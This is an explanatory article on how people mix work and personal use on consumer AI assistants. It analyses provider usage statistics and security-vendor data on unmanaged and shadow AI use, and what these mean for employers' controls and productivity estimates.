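# How work and personal use mix on consumer AI assistants, and what this means for employers' controls and productivity claims

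## What separates work use from personal use of an AI assistant?

A consumer AI assistant is a general chatbot or agent that a company offers to individuals. Users open an account and type or speak requests. The assistant can answer questions, draft text, and create images or code, and newer agents can also carry out tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, usually with a free plan and one or more paid ones. People can use the same product for work and personal requests. Someone may ask it to shorten a report for a manager in the morning and to explain a blood test in the evening, and both requests may appear in the same list of chats.

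Mixing work and personal use creates problems for employers, who cannot govern information in accounts they do not run, and for economists, who must decide which uses were work before they can estimate how much working time the assistants save. Here, work use means use for paid work, and personal use means use for anything else. School and university coursework fits neither label well and is better counted separately where the data allow. People who talk about "personal use" may mean a private question, account, phone or credit card, and a use that is private in one of these ways is often not private in the others.

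### Personal accounts and managed accounts

Providers separate work use from personal use by the type of account. With a personal account, the individual holds the contract and chooses the settings, and no manager or colleague administers the chats. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a contract between OpenAI and the person who signs up, while separate Business Terms govern ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's other services for organisations. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* work the same way for Claude, and they cover the Free, Pro and Max plans even when a subscriber uses them to run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

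"Personal" describes who holds the account, whatever they use it for. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual accounts, include an addendum for commercial or business use, so the company plainly expects some people to use these accounts for work.

A managed account belongs to a workspace, a separate area of the service with its own chats, files and settings, which an employer administers under a business contract. According to OpenAI's *What is a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace?*, the organisation owns and manages the conversations that members hold there. The employer's administrators decide which features members get. How much of the contents they can see depends on the plan and the settings. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators of both ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise may add, suspend and remove members, and Enterprise administrators may also open, share and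 delete what members write. Google similarly ties Gemini's features and data handling on a work or school account to the organisation's licence.

Many people have both kinds of account and keep them in one app. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* describes a switcher that lets someone stay signed in to a work account and a personal one at the same time. Switching moves no chats, files or settings between them, and the owner of an Enterprise workspace can block switching. Microsoft went further in August 2026 and began to combine its consumer and business Copilot apps, with a colour cue to show users which account they are in (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft states that data does not flow between the two sides. Although the data is kept strictly separate, whether a request goes to the right account depends on the user noticing a colour or a name in a menu.

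A personal account can also come under an employer's control. If someone signs up with an employer's email address, OpenAI may add the account to the employer's business account, normally after giving notice, and the employer's administrator can then control it and read its contents. Anthropic reserves a similar right. Some organisations require new members to merge their personal workspace into the company's. OpenAI warns that this transfers all earlier chats and files and cannot be undone. Such transfers justify the word "generally" in OpenAI's usage statistics page, *Signals individual data*, which describes Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts as "generally managed by individuals rather than institutions".

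### Four boundaries

Most people probably distinguish work use from personal use by purpose, meaning whether someone made the request for their job or for themselves. Purpose determines whether a use should count towards productivity at work, but the account they use determines whose contract applies, who sets the rules and who may read the conversation later.

The device and the network form a separate boundary between work and personal use. An employer can install software on a laptop it owns and filter traffic on its own network. It can usually do neither when an employee uses a private phone on a mobile connection, whichever account the phone is signed in to.

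Who pays for an account is easy to check, which may be why people rely on it, but it is the least useful way to tell work use from personal use. An employer that reimburses a ChatGPT Plus subscription still can't administer the account, which remains personal because the contract and settings belong to the employee.

### One employee's day

Hanneke, an invented employee, looks after clients for a packaging manufacturer. Her employer gives its staff ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 but has bought no Copilot licences. She has a free personal Gemini account and pays for Microsoft 365 Premium, a consumer subscription that includes Copilot.

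On the train at eight, an employee pastes a client's complaint and her own irritable reply into Gemini on her phone and asks for something politer. At lunch, on the company laptop, she asks ChatGPT in the company workspace what to do with half a pumpkin. Later, on the same laptop, she opens her Gemini account in the browser and asks what training she would need to move from client work into logistics. In the evening, at home, she finishes a presentation stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for organisations. She opens it in PowerPoint on her own computer with her work login and uses the Copilot from her own subscription to tighten the argument.

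| Request | Purpose | Account | Device and network | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client email, rewritten on the train | Work | Personal | Her phone, mobile network | Nobody (free plan) |
| Pumpkin recipe | Personal | Managed | Company laptop, office network | Employer |
| Training for a career in logistics | Unclear | Personal | Company laptop, office network | Nobody (free plan) |
| Presentation, with Copilot | Work | Work login for the file, personal account for Copilot | Her computer, home network | Hanneke |
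| The same slides, had she pasted them into a ChatGPT Plus account | Work | Personal | Her computer, home network | Hanneke |

None of these requests falls wholly on one side of the four boundaries, but a reply to a client that she wrote at her desk in the company workspace would fall on the employer's side of all four.

Most of these untidy cases are still clear on any single boundary. The email is work that went through a personal account, and the recipe is a private matter in a conversation the employer now owns. Someone who wants to know whether a client's data left the employer's control looks at the account. Someone who wants to know whether the assistant saved the employer any time looks at the purpose, so the two will both be right to classify the same email differently.

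The career question is ambiguous because its purpose is unclear. Hanneke's manager may have suggested a transfer to the logistics department and want her to bring a plan to the next appraisal. She may instead mean to resign, or she may not have decided. She might type exactly the same words in each case, so anyone who sorts messages into work and personal from their text alone would have to guess.

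The presentation is hard to classify because it involves two accounts at once. Microsoft's rule is that data protection depends on the account used to open the file, not the account that supplies Copilot. Microsoft's *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* (Baroudi, 2025) explains that the employee's subscription contributes only the right to use Copilot. The prompts and answers count as the employer's data, the employer can audit them, and her personal account gains no access to the file. She can use Copilot to ask about and edit the document she has open but, unlike a colleague with a company licence, cannot ask about the organisation's other files.

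Microsoft sells these subscriptions and has an interest in calling the arrangement safe. If its description is accurate, though, knowing who paid for an assistant is not enough to tell whose contract and controls cover the data. If Hanneke had pasted the same slides into a ChatGPT Plus account on the same computer, she would also have paid for the assistant herself, but the slides would have gone to a provider under her own contract, in an account that her employer does not administer.

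### Unmanaged and unapproved

The table does not show whether the employer allows each use. That depends on the employer's rules, so the same request could be allowed at one firm and prohibited at another.

Unmanaged work use here means work that someone does with an assistant on a personal account, with or without the employer's approval. Hanneke's email is an example. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. The name adapts "shadow IT", an older term for computer systems that staff set up without going through the central IT department. The two ideas overlap heavily, and people often treat them as the same. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) defines the term as unsanctioned use "without the formal approval or oversight" of the IT department, though use can have one without the other.

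Suppose a small design studio tells its staff to use their own ChatGPT accounts for first drafts, because it does not want to pay for a business plan. The studio has approved this use but has no oversight of it. This is unmanaged work use, though "shadow AI" would be an odd name for it, since the owner suggested it. Now suppose someone at Hanneke's firm uploads a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries to the company's ChatGPT workspace. The firm manages the account and has approved the tool, but its written policy forbids this use. Moving every employee onto managed accounts would end unmanaged work use but would not prevent forbidden uses like this one.

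The distinction also matters when reading statistics. A security company that counts log-ins to personal accounts on a client's network measures, at most, unmanaged use. It would also need to know the client's rules to tell whether the use was approved, and it would need evidence that the people logging in were working.

Microsoft's Copilot arrangement makes it hard to say whether an employer has approved a tool. Baroudi explains that the feature is on by default for commercial customers and always off for government ones, and that administrators can disable it for everyone or for particular groups. A commercial employer that has never heard of the setting has therefore allowed its staff to bring their own Copilot, but only in the sense that nobody has stopped them. Several commenters on Baroudi's post thought the feature should be off until an employer turns it on. One reported disabling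 it almost immediately, saying that it pressures staff to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues. Another welcomed it, comparing it to the headsets and mice they had bought for themselves because the standard issue was worse.

### Phones, file storage and what an assistant adds

The headset comparison belongs to an argument employers had about phones some fifteen years ago, when workers began bringing their own smartphones and tablets to the office, a practice called "bring your own device" (BYOD). According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma*, people disliked carrying two devices and often preferred their own, and IT departments could hardly ignore this when many early iPhone owners were executives. The article cites a Forrester Research survey of almost 10,000 people in 17 countries, in which more than half of information workers owned the devices they used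 for work. IBM's *The New Workplace* (2011), which urged businesses to support BYOD, noted that it often went on without explicit approval. IBM soon found that after allowing personal devices, it still had to decide which services employees could use on them. IAPP (2012), the privacy professionals' association, citing *Wired*, reported that IBM had disabled Apple's voice assistant Siri and file-transfer programs on employees' phones that year and offered a file-transfer program under its own control. Jeanette Horan, IBM's chief information officer, worried that Apple might store the spoken queries. Dark Reading's *IBM Bans Dropbox* reported that the ban covered 400,000 employees and suggested that such a strict rule might not suit small companies.

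What Horan feared about Siri is now normal for AI assistants, which keep whole conversations so that users can return to them. While a file-storage service holds the files people put there, a conversation also records why the user asked, the background the assistant needed and the drafts the user rejected. An assistant with a memory can carry details from one chat into the next, so a client's affairs and the user's own may both influence a later answer. Newer products also carry out tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working when nobody is chatting with them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Its user can reach the same agent through ChatGPT or the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams.

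On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, recommends them for both home and work. The examples from everyday life include getting a cheaper internet bill, searching for a flat, and helping to launch a side business and then continuing to look for customers. The side business is paid work by the definition used here, though not work for an employer.

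Purpose separates work from personal use less clearly with agents of this kind than with chatbots. Hanneke had some purpose each time she typed a request, even if an outsider could not always tell which. A dot may propose or complete a step that nobody asked for, and OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for what it does on their behalf. If Hanneke connected one to a calendar containing client meetings and dentist's appointments, and it moved a meeting to make room for the dentist, the change would serve both her job and her private life.

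## How much of what people do on consumer assistants is work?

About a third of the messages people send from personal ChatGPT accounts are about their work. On Claude the figure is a little under half, though Anthropic counts whole conversations and OpenAI counts single messages. Both companies use a language model to classify a large sample of chats, because there are too many for people to read and few users would want them to. The model has only the words and must guess their purpose, as an outsider would with Hanneke's question about logistics training.

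### How a message gets its label

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, developed the method that OpenAI still uses. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh was at Harvard. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, covering May 2024 to June 2025, and picked one message from each. An internal tool removed names and other identifying details. They then gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the message and up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because many messages would mean little without that context. In the paper's example, a user types "10 more", which makes sense only after an earlier request for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

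The model classified the last message by whether it seemed likely to be part of someone's work or employment. The prompt's example of "likely part of work" was a request to rewrite an HR complaint, and its example of "likely not part of work" was a question about whether ice reduces pimples. The researchers saw only the labels, not the messages.

With only two answers available, everything that is not paid work goes in the same category. That includes coursework, which matters because about one message in ten asked for tutoring or teaching. Ambiguous messages also have to go in one category or the other. Chatterji and colleagues tried adding a third option, "uncertain", and found similar qualitative results, so ambiguous messages probably don't drive the trend. They could still change the share of messages counted as work by a few percentage points.

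Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's labels against human judgments of a sample of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a third-party chatbot built on OpenAI's models. The two sets of labels correlated highly. But the human judges had no more information about the users' purposes than the model had, and the researchers acknowledge that they never observe the true answer. High agreement therefore means that the model's labels are close to a sensible reader's guesses. WildChat's users had also agreed to share their chats for research, and they may ask for different things from people who paste in a client's contract.

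The researchers excluded from the sample the Business, Enterprise and Education plans, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Some of these exclusions probably remove more work than personal use. Staff whose employer has a business plan can do their work there, and people who handle confidential material at work have more reason than most to opt out of training or delete their chats.

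The sampling may also understate work's share. Because the researchers took one message per conversation, a three-line exchange was as likely to be counted as an afternoon of drafting. They then weighted the sample to match each day's total volume, which corrects for growth over time but not for conversation length. If work conversations run longer than private ones, work makes up a somewhat larger share of all messages than the paper estimates.

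### Work messages tripled while their share fell

Chatterji and colleagues compare the average daily number of work and non-work messages in June 2024 and June 2025, with each average taken over a week.

| Messages per day, consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
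| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

The totals are exact counts of all messages people sent on the consumer plans. The table's split between work and non-work is estimated from the sample, assuming that people outside the sample divide their messages the same way as people in it.

People sent ChatGPT 503 million more work messages a day than a year earlier, but work's share of all messages fell because non-work messages grew faster and made up 77% of the increase. The total of 716 million work messages a day is more relevant to an employer worried about what staff type into their own accounts. Work's 27% share is more useful for judging what ChatGPT is mostly for.

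Most of the fall in the share of work messages came from existing ChatGPT users changing how they used it, rather than from new, more casual users joining. The researchers grouped users by the quarter in which they had signed up. Later groups sent a larger proportion of non-work messages than earlier ones, but the proportion also rose within every group. Among people who had joined by the middle of 2024, it stayed very close to the proportion for all users.

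OpenAI has since published figures that fit this in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day after six months than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The figures don't separate work from private tasks. But someone who signs up to fix an awkward email has a limited number of job tasks to add and many private ones, so this broadening would tend to lower the work share of their use even if their work use was growing.

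The share of messages about work varies widely with age. In the 2025 data, users under 26 sent about 46% of the messages from users who gave their age, but only about 23% of their messages concerned work. The work share rose with age, except among people 66 and over, for whom it was 16%. It fell over time in all age groups.

Work messages also differ in kind from private ones. In 56% of them the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a summary, and in 35% the user wanted information or advice. About 40% were writing tasks. Across work and private use together, two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or condense text the user had supplied, which suggests that much work writing starts with someone pasting in an existing document.

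### The share in September 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes the same measurements as the 2025 paper under the name Signals. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026. Work made up 51.6% of messages in July 2024 and 32.2% in September 2026, according to figures that Rijo (2026) took from the spreadsheets behind the Signals charts for *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

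The 32.2% and the 27% for June 2025 come from different series, so the gap between them does not show that work use recovered. Signals uses the paper's prompts, but it now includes the Go plan and samples a million messages a month, and with version 3.0 OpenAI recalculated the earlier months. The recalculated series starts in July 2024 with non-work messages at 48.4%, compared with the paper's 53% for June 2024. Within the recalculated series, the work share fell by 19 points. An earlier release with a much smaller sample, 100,000 conversations according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, also showed a steady decline from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) described the balance in the first quarter of 2026 as "in line with past trends".

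Free accounts have the highest share of personal use. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work, and the other quarter were about work. On Go, the cheapest paid plan, 57.6% were unrelated to work.

OpenAI (2026), in its February description of Signals, says it adds random noise to the published statistics so that nobody can identify individuals from them, and that it withholds figures for small groups. The noise has little effect on a worldwide share taken from a million messages, but it matters more for a small country or a narrow age group, where a shift of a percentage point or two from one month to the next may not reflect a real change.

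Some of the decline may reflect work, most obviously coding, moving to tools that Signals does not cover. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that help with programming, maths and data analysis shrank from 13.5% of messages to 4.6% over the period, in a sample that excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By a rough calculation, if technical help had kept its 13.5% share and all the extra messages counted as work, there would be about 110 messages for every 100 in the actual data, and 42.5 of them, or 38.5%, would be work. The work share would then have fallen by 13 points instead of 19, so on those assumptions the departure of coding explains about a third of the decline. It could explain more if coding would otherwise have grown faster than everything else, which is quite possible given how much programmers now delegate to agents.

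Work messages also leave the sample when an employer buys a business plan. Axios notes that enthusiasts who used their own ChatGPT accounts for work often persuaded their companies to pay for Enterprise. Their recipes and holiday plans stay in the consumer data, so the work share falls even if nobody works differently. OpenAI accepts that its figures probably understate business use for this reason. It is unknown how much of the 19 points this explains, because the consumer data doesn't identify the people who moved.

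The shift toward older users should by itself have raised the overall work share, because young adults had a low work share in the 2025 paper. People aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. The overall work share fell anyway, which supports the finding that individuals are using the assistant more for personal matters.

### What people ask for at work

Signals also sorts work messages by activity, using O*NET, a database of occupations and tasks sponsored by the US Department of Labor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. In *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, Rijo (2026) calculated from the files that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of American work messages in the first quarter of 2026 and 19.4% of German ones. Thinking creatively was second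 in the US, at 15.6%. The O*NET category for programming and software work fell in a year from 11.7% to 6.7% of work messages in the US and from 12.7% to 8.4% in Germany. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in the US.

The work share is becoming harder to measure as coding moves to other products and advice makes up more of what remains. A request for a database query is easy to recognise as work, and a draft contract usually is too. A request for advice gives fewer clues to its purpose. "How do I tell someone that their plan won't work?" could come from a project manager or from someone whose brother wants to open a bar.

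### Work, private life and coursework on Claude

Anthropic publishes a comparable series, the Anthropic Economic Index, but it gives each conversation a single label and puts coursework in a third category, separate from work and personal use. Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its previous sample, from November 2025.

| Share of conversations on Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
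|---|---|---|
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Work (the remainder) | about 46% | about 46% |

The share of personal use rose by exactly as much as the share of coursework fell, and the share of work hardly changed. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to students being on winter break in some countries, and says a rise in sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. Both explanations are plausible, but two separate weeks, one of them during school holidays, are weak evidence for a trend. The stable work share is more surprising, because coding was moving away from Claude.ai at the time. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% on Anthropic's interface for developers, which also includes Claude Code. Other kinds of work must therefore have grown as a share of Claude.ai use.

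Comparing Claude with ChatGPT requires counting coursework as non-work. On that basis, 54% of Claude conversations were non-work in February 2026, against 67.8% of ChatGPT messages in September. Part of the difference is due to who uses each product. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February even after the migration, whereas programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper. The rest may come from the unit of measurement. A long work session counts once on Claude, however many messages it contains.

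Newer users are more casual on both ChatGPT and Claude, and older ChatGPT users have also been moving toward personal use. Chatterji and colleagues followed the same sign-up groups on ChatGPT through time. They found that personal use grew within each group and that later groups sent proportionally more personal messages. Anthropic instead compared different people in the same week. Those who had signed up for Claude a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. This gap does not necessarily mean that people turn to work as they gain experience, because those who joined early may have been programmers from the start, and Anthropic could not see the people who had joined a year earlier and given up.

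### Weekdays, evenings and weekends

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously instead of from a single week, so it could track use by day and hour. The figures cover ordinary Claude chats and Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and the increase was largest in high-income countries. At weekends, the share of conversations about business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks fell, while the share about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice rose.

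Even on weekends, a little over half of Claude use was work or coursework. On weekdays, more than a third of conversations were personal, although some of these will have taken place at home in the evening. Use also changes through the day. Requests for news peak at seven in the morning, business correspondence at ten or eleven, and recipes at six in the evening, when they are 2.3 times as frequent as on average.

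The time of a request is a poor guide to its purpose. Conversations about starting a business, which is also paid work, are most common on Saturdays and Sundays. Job applications drop at the weekend along with what Anthropic calls other work-related tasks, but applying for a job is personal by the definition used here, since nobody pays the applicant for it. Someone who applies at eleven on a Tuesday may be doing it on their employer's time.

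The work tasks people bring to Claude at night or at the weekend belong to better-paid occupations more often than those they bring during office hours. This holds even when Anthropic excludes computing jobs. One possible explanation is that marketing managers and programmers are more likely than clerical staff to work outside normal hours. Anthropic is cautious about this because it infers the occupation from the task and does not know the user's job, so a florist who asks for a marketing plan on Sunday evening would look like a marketing manager.

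A survey that Anthropic linked to respondents' usage shows a gap between people's jobs and the tasks they use an assistant for. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many of the managers were presumably writing, calculating or looking things up, some of them for personal use.

The type of output is also an unreliable sign of work in the cases that matter most. Anthropic used a model to classify each conversation by the main thing Claude produced, such as a report or a recipe, and as work, personal or coursework. More than 80% of conversations that produced recipes, guidance or creative writing were personal, and 82% of those that produced database queries were work. But plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal, and translations were 42% work and 44% personal. The personal plans were mostly travel itineraries,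 workout schedules and the like, while the work plans tended to concern business ideas or content strategies. An employer that blocked translation on its network to stop personal use, or an economist who counted every plan as time saved at work, would be wrong about half the time.

### Managed accounts

The mix is quite different in accounts that an employer runs. A May 2026 study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a managed product, found that just over 2% of prompts were informal or recreational. That category is narrower than "personal" as used here, because a question about a tax return or a child's fever is personal but not recreational. The share of personal use could well be higher.

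Even with a generous allowance for that, people seem to use personal accounts for work far more readily than they use managed accounts for personal matters. If so, Hanneke's email on the train is ordinary, while her pumpkin recipe is unusual. This may be because people suspect, often correctly, that their employer can read what they type in its workspace, and because nearly everyone has a free assistant on their phone for personal use.

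### What the logs cannot see

Signals would include none of the four requests Hanneke made that day. Her recipe went to an Enterprise workspace, which the sample excludes, and her other requests went to Google and Microsoft. If she had pasted her slides into ChatGPT Plus instead, Signals would have had one work message from her and no sign that she also uses two other assistants for a mixture of purposes. Each provider's figures describe what people do with one kind of account at one company, so they do not show how a person divides their day.

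Counts of users have the same limit. Chatterji and colleagues warn that their number of accounts somewhat exceeds the number of people, because they count email addresses and one person may have several. Someone with separate ChatGPT accounts for work and home would appear as two users, one who uses it only for work and another who uses it only for personal tasks.

OpenAI has some indirect information about users' jobs. For the 2025 paper, a vendor matched about 130,000 users to publicly available employment data, and the researchers could run only approved calculations on groups of at least 100. They found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, but noted that the matched users might not represent everyone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* instead inferred the industry of American Free, Plus and Pro users from their professional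 email addresses. This covers only people who signed up for a consumer plan with a work address, who are probably keener than average to use ChatGPT for their jobs.

Conversations that mix purposes cause a different problem. Some people use one long chat for both a work budget and a birthday present. Chatterji and colleagues would classify a single message from that chat with ten earlier messages as context, so the model could label a private question as work because it followed messages about the budget. Anthropic would have to give the whole conversation one label. These errors may or may not cancel out across a million chats. An assistant with a long memory also gives people more reason to keep everything in one place.

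The companies are also studying their own customers, and they can benefit from emphasizing either work or personal use. OpenAI sells business plans, which heavy use at work helps promote, and it also sells advertising on the Free and Go plans, for which private use is attractive. Its choice of emphasis is easier to see than any bias in its counting. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) opens with how the world is putting ChatGPT to work and describes people as increasingly using it "particularly for professional pursuits". Its main evidence is that people ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task more than twice as often at work as outside it. This describes how people use ChatGPT at work, rather than how much of their use is work. In the same data series, work messages are a minority, and their share is smaller than two years earlier.

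Independent researchers can test how the model sorts public conversations and recalculate every trend, because OpenAI has published the exact prompts, the paper's replication package includes labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages, and anyone may reuse the Signals files (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*). Only the provider can draw a fresh sample of private messages, so a figure that does not depend on the provider has to come from asking workers what they do or from watching the traffic on an employer's network.

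## How much work goes through accounts the employer does not manage?

Among employed Americans who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer paid. Across all plans, the share was half. These figures come from *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey of 2,021 US adults that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos on 3–5 March 2026. Half of the adults surveyed had used an AI tool in the past week. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so the respondents should represent the population better than volunteers for an online poll would.

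These are percentages of people, not of messages or minutes. Each is based on at most a few hundred respondents, so it could be off by several percentage points. They are still good evidence that unmanaged work use is common, because a free or self-paid plan is normally a personal account. They also miss lighter work use, so someone who mostly asks a free assistant for recipes but drafts one client email a week with it is counted in the other 62%.

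The survey also suggests that at least about half of the people who use AI at least as much for work as privately rely on a free plan or one they buy themselves. This rough estimate assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one of the three groups. Employer-paid subscribers then cannot exceed about 32% of employed users, because a larger group would push the overall figure above half. Even at that limit, they would make up only 48% of the people who use AI at least as much for work as privately. The real share must be lower, because the limit assumes that nobody pays for their own plan, and some people do. Some of the users counted as having a free plan or their own may have a managed account without knowing it, for instance if they think of the Copilot that comes with their company's Microsoft licence as free.

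### What security companies can see

Security companies can observe account use directly. Their software, which runs on company laptops, in browsers or on the network, records which AI services staff open and whether they signed in with a company account. These companies also sell the controls meant to keep staff off personal accounts, so they gain from alarming numbers.

Netskope, a cloud security company, published the shares of its customers' staff who used personal accounts, who used managed accounts, and who used both in October 2024 and October 2025. The first and third rows below are calculated from these shares by subtraction.

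| Staff who used generative AI | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account only | 74% | 38% |
| Both kinds of account | 4% | 9% |
| Managed account only | 21% | 53% |
| Any personal account | 78% | 47% |

IT Pro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* shows that Netskope's headline figure of 47% includes people who also had a company account. Much of the fall from 78% to 47% seems to have come late in the year. TechIntelPro reported a Netskope figure of 72% around May 2025, which would mean a drop of six points in the first seven months and 25 in the next five. Large companies may have bought licences in bulk that summer, or Netskope's customer base or method may have changed.

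Although the share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell to 47%, the total number of users at the average customer tripled over the same year. As a result, about 1.8 times as many people used personal accounts as before.

The share of people who use both managed and personal accounts rose from 4% in 2024 to 9% in 2025, as far more people got managed accounts. People with a managed account did not become more likely to use a personal one too. About 16% did so in 2024 and about 15% in 2025. Netskope nevertheless takes the overall rise as a sign that company tools still lack convenience or features. In Europe, 15% of all users have both kinds of account, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

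If Hanneke's employer had been a Netskope customer, the data would have included her personal Gemini account because she typed a career question into it on the company laptop, even though that question may not have been work. The data would have missed the work she did on her phone, the client email. In Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned employers about such gaps: "IT security teams should not assume they are seeing the full picture."

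Other security companies count conversations or "usage" instead of people. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a company Akamai recently bought, whose software monitors staff's use of AI. Staff had signed in with a personal identity in 47% of workplace AI conversations. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14.4% ran on a personal licence, such as a free plan that someone had opened with a work address. In total, about 55% of conversations were outside company licences. The report's text also describes the 14.4% as a share of all workplace conversations, which would bring the total to 62%, but its chart supports 55%.

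Cyberhaven, which tracks the movement of data inside companies, found lower shares, with 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 24.9% of Gemini use going through personal accounts. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* describes this in its key findings as one-third of *employees* using personal accounts, and Claims Journal repeated that version. The share of use and the share of employees are different quantities and would match only by coincidence.

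A figure from the telecoms company Verizon changed meaning in a similar way. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches as stating that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as using unapproved "shadow AI". The report also found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through accounts that were not the company's.

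### What the 64.5% is a percentage of

Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring software for AI use, is the only one of these companies that also sorted the activity by purpose. *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) covers 1,935,247 minutes of AI sessions at the company's customers over seven weeks ending in April 2026. A language model labelled each conversation as business, personal or ambiguous. Overall, 74.6% of the minutes were business, 13.3% personal and 12.1% ambiguous.

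Harmonic's two best-known figures have different denominators:

- 64.5% is the share of activity *on personal accounts* that was work, leaving out the ambiguous minutes.
- 45.6% is the share of *personal-use minutes* that people spent on enterprise plans their employer paid for.

"Personal" refers to the account in the first figure and to the purpose in the second. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* correctly gives the first figure as a share of AI use on personal accounts, but its subheading shortens this to two-thirds of "personal AI use", and a few lines later it uses "personal AI activity" to mean private questions. IT Brief Australia's *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* (2026) states that employees "use personal AI accounts for work 64.5% of the time". A reader could easily misread this as saying that 64.5% of employees' AI use for work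 is on personal accounts. The looser wording began in the headline of Harmonic Security's press release, although the text below it is precise.

An invented example shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose a company's staff spend 1,000 minutes with AI assistants, 300 on personal accounts and 700 on managed accounts. Work makes up 64.5% of the use on personal accounts and 80% on managed accounts.

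| Minutes | Work | Personal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 193.5 | 106.5 | 300 |
| Managed accounts | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| All accounts | 753.5 | 246.5 | 1,000 |

Staff spend 193.5 of their 753.5 working minutes on personal accounts, so about 26% of the work is unmanaged. With the same total time and work shares, the unmanaged share would be 8% if they spent 100 minutes on personal accounts and 55% if they spent 600. Work makes up 64.5% of personal-account time in all three cases, so an employer cannot use that figure to estimate how much of its work is unmanaged unless it also knows how staff divide their time between the two kinds of account.

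Harmonic does not publish that division, but its other figures allow an estimate. Paid consumer plans, free plans and guest use accounted for 45.4% of personal-use minutes, or about 6% of all minutes. If that 6% is the 35.5% of personal-account activity that was not work, then work on the same accounts made up about 11% of all minutes. Work made up 74.6% of all minutes, so by this estimate about 15% of work minutes were on accounts the employer does not manage.

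The figures for departments suggest more unmanaged use. According to IT Brief Australia, legal staff did 81% of their AI use on enterprise plans, sales and marketing staff 39% and operations staff only 18%. Combining the legal or the sales and marketing figure with that department's share of all enterprise use implies that enterprise plans held either 68% or 49% of all AI time, depending on the department used, so Harmonic's numbers are not quite consistent. If all other use had been on personal accounts, 24% to 39% of working minutes would have been unmanaged. The true share would be lower, because some of that use was on plans such as ChatGPT Team, which employers also manage.

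Even the highest of these estimates leaves about 60% of the working minutes in accounts that the employer manages. Harmonic's own figures therefore contradict its conclusion that companies which govern only the accounts they issue are governing "a minority of where work actually happens".

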